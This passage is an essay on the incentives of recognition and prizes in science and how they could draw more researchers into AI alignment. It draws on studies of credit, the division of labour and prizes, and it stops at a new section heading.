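# Making AI alignment research a prestigious career for ambitious researchers

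## How recognition steers what researchers work on

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of safety research, which also includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are strange or hostile), testing for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring. Capabilities research mainly aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Safety and capabilities research require many of the same skills. Someone who can train a neural network to write better code can usually learn to test one for deception, so the size of the safety field depends a good deal on what such people want from their careers.

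Researchers want recognition, among other things, and for most of the history of machine learning it went to the people who made systems more capable. Those who would like more safety research have tried to change this with cash prizes, conference awards, competitive fellowships and public credit. These efforts are a form of field-building, which aims to increase the number and quality of people in a research field rather than to do the research itself. Whether they can work depends on how much recognition influences what scientists work on. Sociologists, philosophers and economists have studied that question for decades, mostly with physicists, chemists and biologists in mind.

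Prestige, or status, is a researcher's standing among people whose opinion affects their career, such as hiring committees, reviewers and admired colleagues. It is relative, so one group's gain can be another's loss. Credit is recognition for a particular piece of work, such as authorship, citations, an award or press attention. Over time, a researcher's credit adds up to prestige.

Recognition is a different motive from pay or interest in the problem. One person may join a safety team at a lower salary because the problem frightens or interests them. Another may take the same job because the strongest students in their graduate programme all applied for it. The two hires look the same from the outside until a rival employer offers double the salary or the topic goes out of fashion.

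### What scientists get for a discovery

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote that scientists receive their rewards mainly "in the coin of recognition" from other scientists. Researchers give away their findings by publishing them and receive recognition in return. On one account that Merton cites, money mostly reinforces this exchange. Recognition can be a Nobel Prize, a seat in an academy or a law named after its discoverer, or something humbler, such as a big office or the attention of graduate students.

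Merton noted in 1968 that some awards carried less prestige than the Nobel but more money. He also saw that honoured scientists get better facilities, which help them do further work that earns recognition. In machine learning, the equivalent of better facilities would be computing power and a team.

Scientists usually assign credit by a norm called the priority rule. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, quote the philosopher Michael Strevens's statement of it: scientists earn rewards only for actual achievement, not for effort or talent, and only the first discovery of something counts as an achievement. Taken literally, the rule gives no reward to a scientist who makes the same discovery second.

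In real races, the losing teams are penalized but keep most of the credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, a study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, used the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, to find cases where teams of structural biologists had raced for the same result. The losing teams were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21 percent fewer citations.

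The first person to discover something does not always get the credit. The standard checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods segregate is named after Thomas Schelling, but Rubin and Schneider point out that James Sakoda had a more general version in his dissertation some twenty years earlier, and that it appeared in the same journal one issue before Schelling's. Schelling wrote an accessible book, people cited what they had read, and the citations brought him prestige. Nobody cheated, and no committee decided who should get the credit.

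Fame skews the exchange further. Merton drew on interviews in which Nobel laureates repeatedly said that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. It appears when a famous and an obscure scientist write a paper together, and when they make the same discovery separately. Early in one physicist's career, a famous man got the credit for something the physicist had also worked out. Later, the physicist suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas himself.

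The laureates saw this mainly as an injustice. Merton thought it was also useful, because scientists cannot read everything and a famous name helps a paper get noticed. He cites a finding that any one chemist read only about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals. An unknown researcher who enters a neglected topic can expect a below-average share of the available credit, but an eminent one may draw readers to the whole topic.

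### Why credit-seekers might divide the work well

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that scientists who seek recognition can do better as a community than scientists who care only about finding the answer. In his example, a community of chemists wants to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which everyone agrees is more likely to work, or they can guess and build toy models. Each chemist cares only about finding the answer, so they all choose crystallography and nobody builds models. In Kitcher's story, crystallography never reveals the structure, and the chemists are still trying it.

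Suppose there are 90 chemists (the numbers here are illustrative, not Kitcher's). Given enough chemists, the X-ray method has a 60 percent chance of success and model-building has a 30 percent chance. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed. If everyone works on the X-ray method, the community has a 60 percent chance of finding an answer.

If the chemists are selfish, each will choose the method that gives them the best chance of winning the prize for finding the structure. Everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win. With all 90 on X-rays, each has a 1 in 150 chance. If one person building models is nearly as likely to succeed as a larger group, the first chemist to switch has close to a 30 percent chance of the prize. Others follow, and the advantage of switching shrinks with each one. They stop when 60 people use X-rays and 30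 build models, because everyone then has a 1 in 100 chance and nobody gains by switching. The community's chance of finding the structure has risen to nearly 90 percent, although none of the chemists was trying to improve it.

In general, if *N* researchers choose between methods with prospects *p*₁ and *p*₂, the stable number on the first is

*n*\* = *p*₁*N* / (*p*₁ + *p*₂).

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Michael Strevens (2003) treated any scheme of scientific rewards as a way to divide effort among research programmes for the greatest benefit to society. He argued that the priority rule does this especially well in some situations. Working on a crowded programme lowers a scientist's odds of being first, which pushes some scientists towards less promising programmes without anyone assigning them.

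Kitcher also found that this can fail when a method produces almost nothing until a critical mass of people work on it. Suppose each method needs 27 of the 90 chemists to reach its full promise, with slow returns at the start. On the curve Kitcher uses for such cases, the first chemist to switch to model-building has roughly a 1 in 830 chance of the prize, against 1 in 150 for staying. So nobody switches, even though the 60–30 split would still be stable if the community could reach it. Kitcher's remedy is an autocratic lab director who switches methods and takes the graduate students along. With these numbers, seven people switching together would each have a slightly better chance than if they stayed, and others would then follow. This is an argument for starting a field by recruiting people in groups.

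The models also require scientists to know a great deal. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, rebuilt them as a computer simulation in which 500 scientists chose between two projects. Both projects had the same payoff and the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach that maximum. When every scientist could see what the others were doing, the simulation reproduced the earlier results. Muldoon and Weisberg then shortened the distance over which scientists could see each other's choices. Scientists needed a radius of about 24 units to see everyone. At 12 or less, most scientists chose the easier project, and below 7 nobody worked on the harder one. The exact thresholds depended on how densely the scientists were packed, but the pattern held across many settings.

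Other models give similar results. Rubin and Schneider found that when credit spreads through uneven social networks, prestige can concentrate among well-connected scientists and draw labour away from its best division. In Heesen's *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, scientists trade off impact, speed and the probability of success, and those who maximise credit do not form particularly effective communities. So Kitcher and Strevens showed that selfish ambition can divide researchers well, but not that it usually does.

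### Two pools of credit

Kitcher's chemists choose between methods for a single problem, whereas an AI researcher who chooses between capabilities and safety is choosing between fields. Kitcher mentions that kind of choice only at the end of his paper, where he warns that retraining may get in the way. A cruder model applies his idea to the choice between fields, with invented numbers that serve only to illustrate the logic.

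Suppose *N* researchers care about nothing except credit. Capabilities work offers a fixed pool of credit *A*, safety work offers a fixed pool *B*, and the people in each field split its pool equally. Anyone who would get a bigger share in the other field moves there. If *s* people work on safety, the movement stops when

*B*/*s* = *A*/(*N* − *s*), which gives *s*/*N* = *B*/(*A* + *B*).

The fraction of researchers in safety equals safety's fraction of all the credit. Here is how that works out for 1,000 researchers:

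| Capabilities pool | Safety pool | People in safety | Credit per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 3 | 30 | 0.100 |
| 97 | 9 | about 85 | 0.106 |
| 48.5 | 3 | about 58 | 0.052 |
| 194 | 3 | about 15 | 0.197 |

Tripling the safety pool nearly triples the number of people in safety. Halving the capabilities pool nearly doubles that number, even though safety researchers get no more credit than before. The last row is discouraging because half the safety researchers leave when recognition for capabilities work doubles and recognition for safety work stays the same. Only the ratio of the pools matters, so a prize programme for safety research could grow every year and safety could still lose researchers if the capabilities pool grew faster. An even split would require a safety pool about 32 times as large as at the starting point.

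The model leaves out pay, which can matter as much as credit. If capabilities jobs pay a premium that researchers value at 0.05 units of credit, half of a share in the first row, the number of people in safety falls from 30 to about 20.

The simple model also leaves out interest. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 would work on safety regardless of credit. Tripling the pool still brings the total to about 85, but only 35 of them are new, compared with 55 in the simple model. Those 35 are the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the prize, fellowship or award. A headcount taken afterwards can't isolate this effect because it includes the 50 who would have come anyway.

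Equal shares are unrealistic as well, since researchers differ in talent and reputation and entering a new field takes time. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models both. Each scientist has some "scientific capital" (ability, money and connections) and faces a fixed cost to join a race for a big problem. A scientist's chance of winning equals their share of all the capital in the race.

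In their example, Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob 5 and Carol 4, and the reward for solving the problem is 20. After costs, Alice can expect to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol would lose 0.84 by joining, so she stays out. By the same formula, a reward slightly above 24 would bring her in. The number of people working on the problem would then rise by half, but their total capital would rise by only about a quarter, because the larger reward attracts the person with the least capital. A prize for safety research could have a similarly limited effect if the strongest potential entrants have already joined the field.

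The model's biggest omission is whether credit tracks real value. In Kitcher's example, the prize goes to someone who has found the structure of the molecule, so a method earns credit only as often as it works, which is why selfishness serves the community. The sizes of *A* and *B*, however, depend only on what the people who give credit admire. If they admire safety papers that make no system safer, 85 researchers in the model will still write them.

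## Why capabilities work carried more prestige before 2023

The reviewers and readers of three machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, largely decide how much credit capabilities and alignment research each get. Acceptance and awards at these conferences count heavily in hiring and promotion. Before 2023, these reviewers and readers gave most of their credit to papers about systems that outperformed earlier ones, and very little to alignment papers.

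Observers have attributed the greater prestige of capabilities work before 2023 to how machine learning measures success, the field's values and funding, the pleasure of discovery, and the unusual venues where alignment researchers published. Alignment research may also have deserved its lower standing because it had produced few results. Anyone planning a prize needs to know which explanation is right, because a prize can make up for a lack of recognition more easily than a lack of results.

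### Public scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way to mark the answers. Someone who builds a better image classifier can run it on the same pictures as everyone else and report its error rate. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reports that on one common test people made mistakes 5 percent of the time and Google's network 4.8 percent. Anyone in the field could recognize the progress from those two numbers.

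A good score could also pay off quickly. In 2013 the British company DeepMind published results for a system that learned to play seven Atari games, with no instruction except to improve its score. It beat all earlier algorithms at six of the games and played three at a superhuman level. Weeks later Google bought the company, reportedly for half a billion dollars.

Alignment researchers had nothing like this to show. A system that behaves as intended on every test may still behave differently in an untested situation, and the systems that worried these researchers most did not exist yet. In *Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay on changing researchers' incentives, Ruthenis (2022) wrote that the industry cares about success that is easy to measure, problems that break cleanly into parts, and profit. By Ruthenis's account, alignment research at the time offered none of these.

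A commenter on the essay thought machine-learning researchers underrated techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, partly because nobody had marketed the techniques to them. The techniques also lacked benchmarks and datasets, and the experiments needed human subjects and a fair amount of computing power. Ruthenis attributes the trouble to the alignment problem itself, but if the commenter is right, somebody could fix part of the trouble by building a dataset.

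### What the most cited papers valued

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what the field admired by studying the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and annotated more than 3,500 sentences with any "value" the sentence upheld, meaning a property that the writers treated as desirable in machine-learning research. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them.

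| What the paper invokes or mentions | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Any need of society | 32% |
| Any possible negative effect | 2% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Two papers in the sample mentioned a possible negative effect, and only one of them discussed it. The sample included papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images, but none of those mentioned surveillance or deepfakes.

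Because this coding involves judgement, pairs of annotators both read 40 percent of the papers. They agreed on the values in a sentence 87 percent of the time, but corrected for chance, their agreement was a moderate 0.45. They agreed more on whether a paper discussed negative effects (0.79) and on how the values ranked (0.80, on a different measure). Differences of a few points between values in the table mean little, but the gap between performance and possible harm is far too large for the coding to explain.

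Birhane and colleagues also noticed that authors used "success", "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for accuracy. Authors could have used the same words for systems that were becoming safer.

The study is limited as evidence about prestige because it covers papers that readers had already rewarded, and a paper about a better classifier will naturally mention performance. Showing that the field penalized safety work would require comparing safety papers with capabilities papers of similar quality. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that a community that prizes performance steers later researchers towards it, and that their papers then reinforce the preference. This is plausible, but the study by Birhane and colleagues does not measure it.

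Their sample also contains an exception. Two of the sentences they print as random examples concern robust accuracy, which is how often a classifier still gives the right answer when someone has altered its inputs to fool it. Robustness is part of safety research, yet this work was among the most cited in machine learning. Other examples come from theory papers that offer a proof or a mathematical bound and no leaderboard score. So the field seems to have admired results that a stranger could check, rather than simply disliking safety, and a benchmark score is the easiest such result to get.

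### Money, computing power and products

Bostrom told The New Yorker that a one percent improvement to an algorithm that recommends books on Amazon is worth a lot of money. A similar improvement in alignment theory had no buyers. By 2015, companies were hiring PhDs so fast that researchers worried universities would lose their top talent.

The companies also had the computers. According to Transformer's 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, less than a decade earlier a university could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors. By 2025, a leading model needed more than 100,000. A capabilities researcher at a rich company could therefore run experiments that nobody else could.

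Birhane and colleagues found company authors on 24 percent of the most cited machine learning papers from 2008–09 and 55 percent of those from 2018–19. When they also counted funding, 79 percent of the later papers had corporate ties.

The preference for performance cannot have begun with money, though. Only four of the 100 papers did not invoke performance, so nearly all the papers from 2008–09 must have invoked it, and fewer than a quarter of papers had a company author at that time. Companies later found that the preference suited them and paid for much more of the same work.

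Money could pull people towards safety too. When Elon Musk pledged $10 million in 2015 for academics to study AI safety, researchers applied for it. Their applications are weak evidence that they respected the field, since people will take money to study things they don't admire. Ruthenis wrote in 2022 that the safety field was not short of funding and might even pay some recruits more. If so, lack of funding was no longer the main obstacle for alignment, at least outside the big companies.

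### The appeal of discovery

Some people would have worked on capabilities even if there had been no prizes to win. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent decades developing the neural networks behind modern AI, told Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

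The better-known phrase "technically sweet" comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the atomic bomb. Hinton didn't use it in that answer, and the reporter for The New Yorker added the comparison. But Hinton told a newspaper in 2023 that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when people asked him this question.

Hinton's remark is only one person's account, but it is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe. It is less clear what the remark explains. Hinton took up neural networks in 1972, when few researchers believed in them, so curiosity first led him to an unfashionable subject. Curiosity could equally lead someone into interpretability. The appeal of discovery explains why some capabilities researchers would stay in the field whatever award committees did, but it does much less to explain why thousands joined once the field had fame and money.

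### A fringe reputation

Alignment's origins outside academia also hurt its prestige. The publication Transformer traces the field's modern form to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Many prominent safety researchers credit his writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. A few established academics took up the subject, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for it at Berkeley. But until quite recently most academics saw it as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

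Part of the prestige gap came from disagreement about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2015, when AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door, The New Yorker reported that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it "ridiculous" to discuss such things so early. Even Krueger (2023), who asked in *Facing AI extinction* why so many AI researchers dismissed the danger, wrote that before 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. Awards would not make alignment look less premature to a researcher who thinks such systems are a century away.

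Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, nearly all chosen because they had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 said they would have to learn more first, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive.

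The true figures were probably lower. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 percent of the people contacted from the conference lists replied, and thought the people who did were more likely to be friendly and have time to talk. Even so, the interviews suggest that alignment research suffered as much from being little known as from being looked down on. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, which used different survey data, found more sympathy for alignment research among people with five years' experience or less. They may have had less invested in the old ranking of topics, or they may have started their careers when AI was already improving fast.

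### Publishing where academics did not look

Alignment researchers outside universities and large companies often published on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Joining the Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and Transformer notes that a professional job in alignment is not enough. Researchers could therefore gain status on the forums, but hiring committees in computer science took no notice of it.

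In a short post, *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) recounted urging people in this community to write up their work for machine-learning conferences. They first said they didn't need to, because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. When he pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they didn't know how to write such papers. When he suggested that they learn or hire help, they said they were all too busy and nobody wanted to.

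Krueger concluded that they had an incentive problem, and that funders should pay only for work that outsiders could read and judge. He also offered a cynical interpretation, that leaving research unpublished protects a researcher's position because newcomers have to come and talk to them and nobody more skilled can discredit the work. He later added that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives.

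One commenter replied that the moat was implausible, since anybody can follow a link to a forum post, and thought people either disliked the chore of academic writing or had judged correctly that it wasn't worth their time. They conceded that forum authors risk having their ideas stolen and get fewer citations and less recognition. Another commenter estimated that preparing results for a conference would halve the amount of research done for some projects. On LessWrong's copy of the post, someone who had moved there from neuroscience called forum publishing far superior to journals, because experts discuss the work in public within days, without waiting for peer review.

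These defences are strongest on speed, but most machine-learning researchers had also stopped waiting for peer review and posted preprints, papers put online before any review. A preprint would have been nearly as fast as a forum post and much easier for an academic to cite, though it took more work to write and the main preprint server sometimes rejected submissions that did not look like research articles. Alignment researchers who published only on a forum mainly gave up an audience, and were in a weaker position than James Sakoda, whose checkerboard model had at least appeared in a journal.

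Krueger's evidence is a stylized memory of a few conversations, and it excludes safety researchers at universities and large AI companies, who had ordinary reasons to publish. Other safety researchers got funding and status largely from people who already shared their concerns, so a conference paper would have earned them little that they needed. This hurt the field as a whole, because ambitious students who followed the conferences saw only part of the alignment work being done.

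### Was the low standing deserved?

Scientists give credit for achievements, and alignment had few. The best evidence that its low standing was fair comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted the field to succeed. In 2016 it arranged an extensive review, partly by outsiders, of five of MIRI's best recent results. All five belonged to "Agent Foundations", a programme of abstract mathematical work on how an ideal agent should reason and decide.

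According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the funder's technical advisers thought MIRI's research programme had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research. They agreed that it was unlikely to help if deep learning, the use of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, companies use deep learning to build the leading systems. The funder still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem early and might improve. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million over three years, but noted that the funder had found the technical quality of the earlier research hard to judge.

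MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable and said that either its exposition was weak or the importance of its results was inherently hard to assess from the papers alone. The second possibility would be a serious problem for any research programme, because if sympathetic experts with time and money cannot tell from a paper whether it matters, a conference reviewer with a stack of other submissions is unlikely to.

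Some of the field's own supporters were still making similar complaints in early 2023. They said that too many alignment researchers did theory with little connection to real models, and that many of the others worked on methods that would probably fail once systems became more capable than the people supervising them.

But the 2016 review assessed only one programme. By 2022 AI companies were training their chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Alignment researchers had helped develop that method, and it clearly worked on the models of the day. It also made chatbots more useful to customers, which may be why it is easy to overlook as an alignment success. Fewer than half of Gates's interviewees had heard of alignment, so most of the field's low standing cannot have come from experts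 who had read the work and thought it was poor.

A small field is also hard to judge by its output. Alignment may have had too few researchers for some of Kitcher's methods to work. We would expect to see few researchers and few results whether the subject was unpromising or had just not attracted enough people.

So the reviewers may have been right about most of the alignment papers they read, and the field may still have had far too few people. The priority rule gives credit for answers, but it has no way to give more credit when the question is urgent. There is therefore a real case for giving alignment work extra recognition, but anyone who does so before the results exist needs another way to tell good work from bad.

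### Early 2023 and the first proposals

Around the start of 2023, contemporaries estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers, and thought that generous. They guessed that at least 100,000 people worked in machine learning, and ICML alone had drawn 30,000 attendees in 2021. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were on the team working on how to align systems more capable than their human supervisors. Ruthenis used a much lower ratio of 49 to 1 between other research and safety, but was unsure of it. The two estimates probably counted different things, but safety was a tiny share of the field in both.

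Ruthenis thought this could change because hardly any AI researcher wants a catastrophe. Most had already heard the argument about risk and rejected it, so repeating it would do little. One alternative was a "sideways" appeal to career motives such as respect, advancement, good pay and a flexible agenda. Safety could appeal to these motives because the field was uncrowded, so a newcomer could hope to make a major contribution, and much of the work needed little computing power. Ruthenis wanted recruiters to be open about why they were making this appeal, and expected it to fail with top researchers but perhaps attract many people entering the field. The model by Bergstrom, Foster and Song is consistent with this view.

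Another proposal was to accept the field's tastes and find safety problems that suited them, with measurable progress and practical uses. Ruthenis most favoured mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. The gain could be large even if each researcher who took up such problems achieved little. With 49 other researchers for every alignment specialist, total alignment progress would nearly double if two fifths of those others made progress at 5 percent of a specialist's rate.

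However, work that suits the industry tends to improve its products. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts, had argued that safety research should aim for no capabilities progress. Ruthenis found that too strict and would accept some progress, as long as researchers didn't advance capabilities faster than they would have otherwise.

The boldest ideas aimed to change researchers' tastes. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, suggested that if it became normal for researchers to partly understand their own models, they would start to find their remaining ignorance alarming. He compared them to people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood, and who do not miss structural analysis until they have seen it done. Logan Riggs proposed paying top machine-learning researchers to spend three months on alignment, with a vast sum if they solved it. They would almost certainly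 fail, but they might come away respecting the problem. Ruthenis thought something like this was worth trying, but worried that the researchers might solve some trivial version of the problem and then refuse to accept that their solution did not work.

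## What scientific prizes did to research topics in other fields

Other sciences have awarded prizes for much longer than AI safety has, so they offer a better test of whether a prize draws researchers to a topic. Ambitious scientists might take a prize as a sign that they could build a reputation in the topic, or that someone else has already done the best work and received the credit. Sociologists had made both arguments, but until recently they had little data on whole topics.

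In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) gathered data on 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They followed 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines for ten years before and ten years after each topic's first prize. On every measure they used, the topics that won a prize grew faster afterwards than similar topics that didn't. It is harder to tell whether the prizes caused the growth.

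### Winning topics and their matches

Committees give prizes to people, so Jin and colleagues first had to decide which topics to link to each prize. They linked it to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, about four topics per prize. They sorted papers into topics using Microsoft Academic Graph, a database whose software compared each paper's text with Wikipedia's articles on scientific subjects.

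They then matched each prizewinning topic with five non-winning topics from the same discipline. The two groups had to be similar in each of the ten years before the prize on all six measures: papers, citations, the citations of the topic's leading scientists, scientists who kept publishing on the topic, new entrants, and "stars", meaning the most cited 5 percent of scientists in the discipline.

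After the prize they compared the groups again. If *Y* is the figure for a prizewinning topic in some year and *M* is the average for its five matches, the gap is

Δ = log *Y* − log *M*.

The matching keeps the average gap between prizewinning topics and their matches close to zero before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the average gap in the natural log of papers was 0.335, which means the prizewinning topics were producing about 40 percent more papers than their matches (*e*^0.335 ≈ 1.40).

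| Measure | Prizewinning topics relative to matches, ten years on |
|---|---|
| Papers | +40% |
| Citations | +33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | +25% |
| Scientists who stayed with the topic | +55% |
| New entrants | +37% |
| Star scientists | +47% |

The gaps opened the year after the prize and reached 17 to 30 percent by the fifth year. Nearly half of the new entrants were rookies, whose first publication was on the topic.

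These are averages over thousands of topics, and results for single topics varied a great deal. Only 60 percent of prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. For anyone thinking of founding one prize, that figure is probably more useful than the averages in the table.

### Which prizes went with more growth

The gaps in new entrants and citations were largest for prizes that recognized recent work. Jin and colleagues measured recency by how long before the prize the winner had started on the topic. An increase in recency of one standard deviation went with a gap about 14 percent larger on both measures. The citation gap was also about 5 percent larger for prizes that went almost entirely to one discipline than for general prizes, and about 2 percent larger for prizes that came with money than for those that didn't.

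The small role of money fits Merton's view that scientists mainly reward each other with recognition. Prizes also don't seem to make topics grow by attracting research grants. Jin and colleagues checked records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded work on 2,853 of the prizewinning topics. Before the prize, these topics had received the same NIH funding as their matches or slightly less, and their funding stayed flat afterwards, but they still outgrew the matches. The result was the same when the researchers allowed only NIH-funded topics as matches.

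That rules out funding as an explanation only for the NIH, which pays for medical research. The test can't detect money from companies or foundations, which matters much more in AI.

### Did the prizes cause the growth?

Jin and colleagues describe their tests as non-causal, and a sceptic has plenty to work with.

Prize committees may choose topics that would have grown anyway. Two topics can have identical publication records for ten years even though every expert knows that one has just had a breakthrough. That breakthrough would then bring both the prize and the newcomers. Borjas and Doran (2013) discuss the same problem for individual winners in *Prizes and Productivity*, a study of the top award in mathematics. They think it is milder in mathematics, where a committee cannot know in advance whether someone's unfinished proof will work, and worse in subjects where a promising research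 agenda yields interesting papers whatever the data show. Machine learning looks more like those subjects than like mathematics.

The timing of the growth also suggests foresight. In most sciences, starting, finishing and publishing a project takes more than a few months. Many of the papers behind the first year's gap must have been under way before anyone heard about the prize.

The study's definition of a prizewinning topic may have a subtler problem. Jin and colleagues checked that the winner had published on the topic before the prize, but the ten papers needed for a topic to qualify could apparently include some published after the prize. If so, a topic could count as prizewinning partly because an eminent scientist kept working on it, and such topics probably grow faster even without a prize.

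Even if the prizes did draw people in, the total amount of research may not have risen, because the newcomers might otherwise have worked on similar topics. Suppose a prizewinning topic and its five matches would each have attracted 100 new entrants without the prize (these numbers are invented). If 29 people choose the prizewinning topic instead of one of the others, it gets 129 and the others average about 94. The prizewinning topic then has 37 percent more entrants than its matches, the same gap the study found, even though the total across the six topics is unchanged.

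That would be a disappointing result in most sciences, but in alignment it depends on what the 29 people would otherwise have worked on. The prize has done what its founders wanted if it drew them away from making models more capable, but not if it only moved them from other safety problems.

### The winner's neighbours

In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart looked much more closely at scientists whose work was similar to a winner's. They studied 393 scientists who were appointed Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment is the most prestigious honour an American life scientist can receive fairly early in a career. They found 23,336 "neighbour" papers on nearly the same subjects as the winners' recent work, and paired each with a paper on an unrelated subject from the same journal issue. All of the papers predated the award, so the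 award could not have changed their contents.

Before the appointments, citations to the neighbours and to their pairs followed nearly the same trend. Afterwards the neighbours received about 7 percent fewer citations a year, and their citations did not recover. The loss was mainly among the papers closest in subject to the winner's. Papers whose authors had already collaborated with the winner did not lose citations, but papers by people who collaborated with the winner only later did. This is better evidence of cause than the topic study, because the decline began when the award was announced and was smaller for papers further in subject from the winner's.

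*Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) had found that the same honour gave the winners' own earlier papers only a small and brief boost, so the winners did not simply absorb the attention that neighbour papers lost. Reschke and colleagues suspect that other scientists saw the area as the winner's territory and moved to other areas. As suggestive evidence, they report that citations to neighbour papers fell by about 21 percent from within the same narrow area, compared with 5 percent from outside it.

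The apparent conflict with Jin and colleagues, who found that prizewinning topics gained both citations and people, may come from what the two studies count. Reschke and colleagues followed only papers that already existed, in areas of roughly a hundred papers each, while Jin and colleagues counted everything published on a broader topic. Both results would be right if many newcomers joined a topic but worked on problems slightly different from the winner's and rarely cited the older papers closest to the winner's work. Researchers who had worked on closely related problems for years would then be worse off.

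An award raised attention to the neighbours in the 20 to 30 percent of areas with the fewest citations or the least prestigious journals, an exception that matters for alignment. Reschke and colleagues argue that people doubt whether a young or obscure area is worthwhile, and an award to one member reassures them about the rest. In an established area nobody needs that reassurance, so the award only brings the neighbours more competition for attention.

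Alignment before 2023 looks like the kind of area that would have benefited from a prize. The comparison is loose, though, because even obscure biomedical topics had a secure place in universities, and nearly all the scientists who chose the winners belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. A prize is unlikely to reassure machine-learning researchers if they don't already admire the people awarding it.

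### What mathematicians did after winning

A prize also changes the winner. Every four years, the Fields Medal goes to between two and four mathematicians under 40. It pays only $15,000 but is the most prestigious award in mathematics. Borjas and Doran compared 47 medallists with 43 "contenders", who had won other major prizes and whose early work was highly cited.

The comparison works because missing the medal was often a matter of luck. Oded Schramm was born three weeks too early to be eligible in 2002, and a younger collaborator of his won in 2006.

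Before the medal was awarded, medallists and contenders each published three or four papers a year. Afterward, the medallists published about 24 percent less than expected from the comparison with contenders. They also took on slightly fewer students, and their papers were less likely to be among the most cited in mathematics.

Medallists' output fell partly because they started exploring unfamiliar fields. Before the medal, about 5 percent of the papers in either group were far from the author's usual fields. Afterwards the figure rose to 10 percent for contenders and 25 percent for medallists. Borjas and Doran estimate that the medal raised the chance that a paper would be in an unfamiliar field by about 0.15, and that such a paper took an extra 0.2 years to prepare. At four papers a year, the extra preparation takes 0.15 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.12 years of work annually, which explains about half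 of the fall in output.

Exploring new topics after winning a prize was sometimes very productive. Stephen Smale won the Fields Medal for work in topology, then turned to oscillators, which a young physicist thought were a subject for beginners. His reputation was safe, so he could risk looking foolish, and he went on to build the mathematical foundations of chaos theory.

Someone who wins a prize for alignment research could use the same freedom to leave alignment. But people who have already won the top honours for capabilities work are unusually free to take up a subject their colleagues find odd, so they would not need another medal to move into alignment.

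Borjas and Doran warn that other prizes may work differently, because mathematicians need little equipment, while a prize in a laboratory science might bring funding that raises output. Their study also measures only what happens after the contest, comparing winners with near-winners, so it would not show whether the hope of winning had made hundreds of younger mathematicians work harder.

### The price of changing topic

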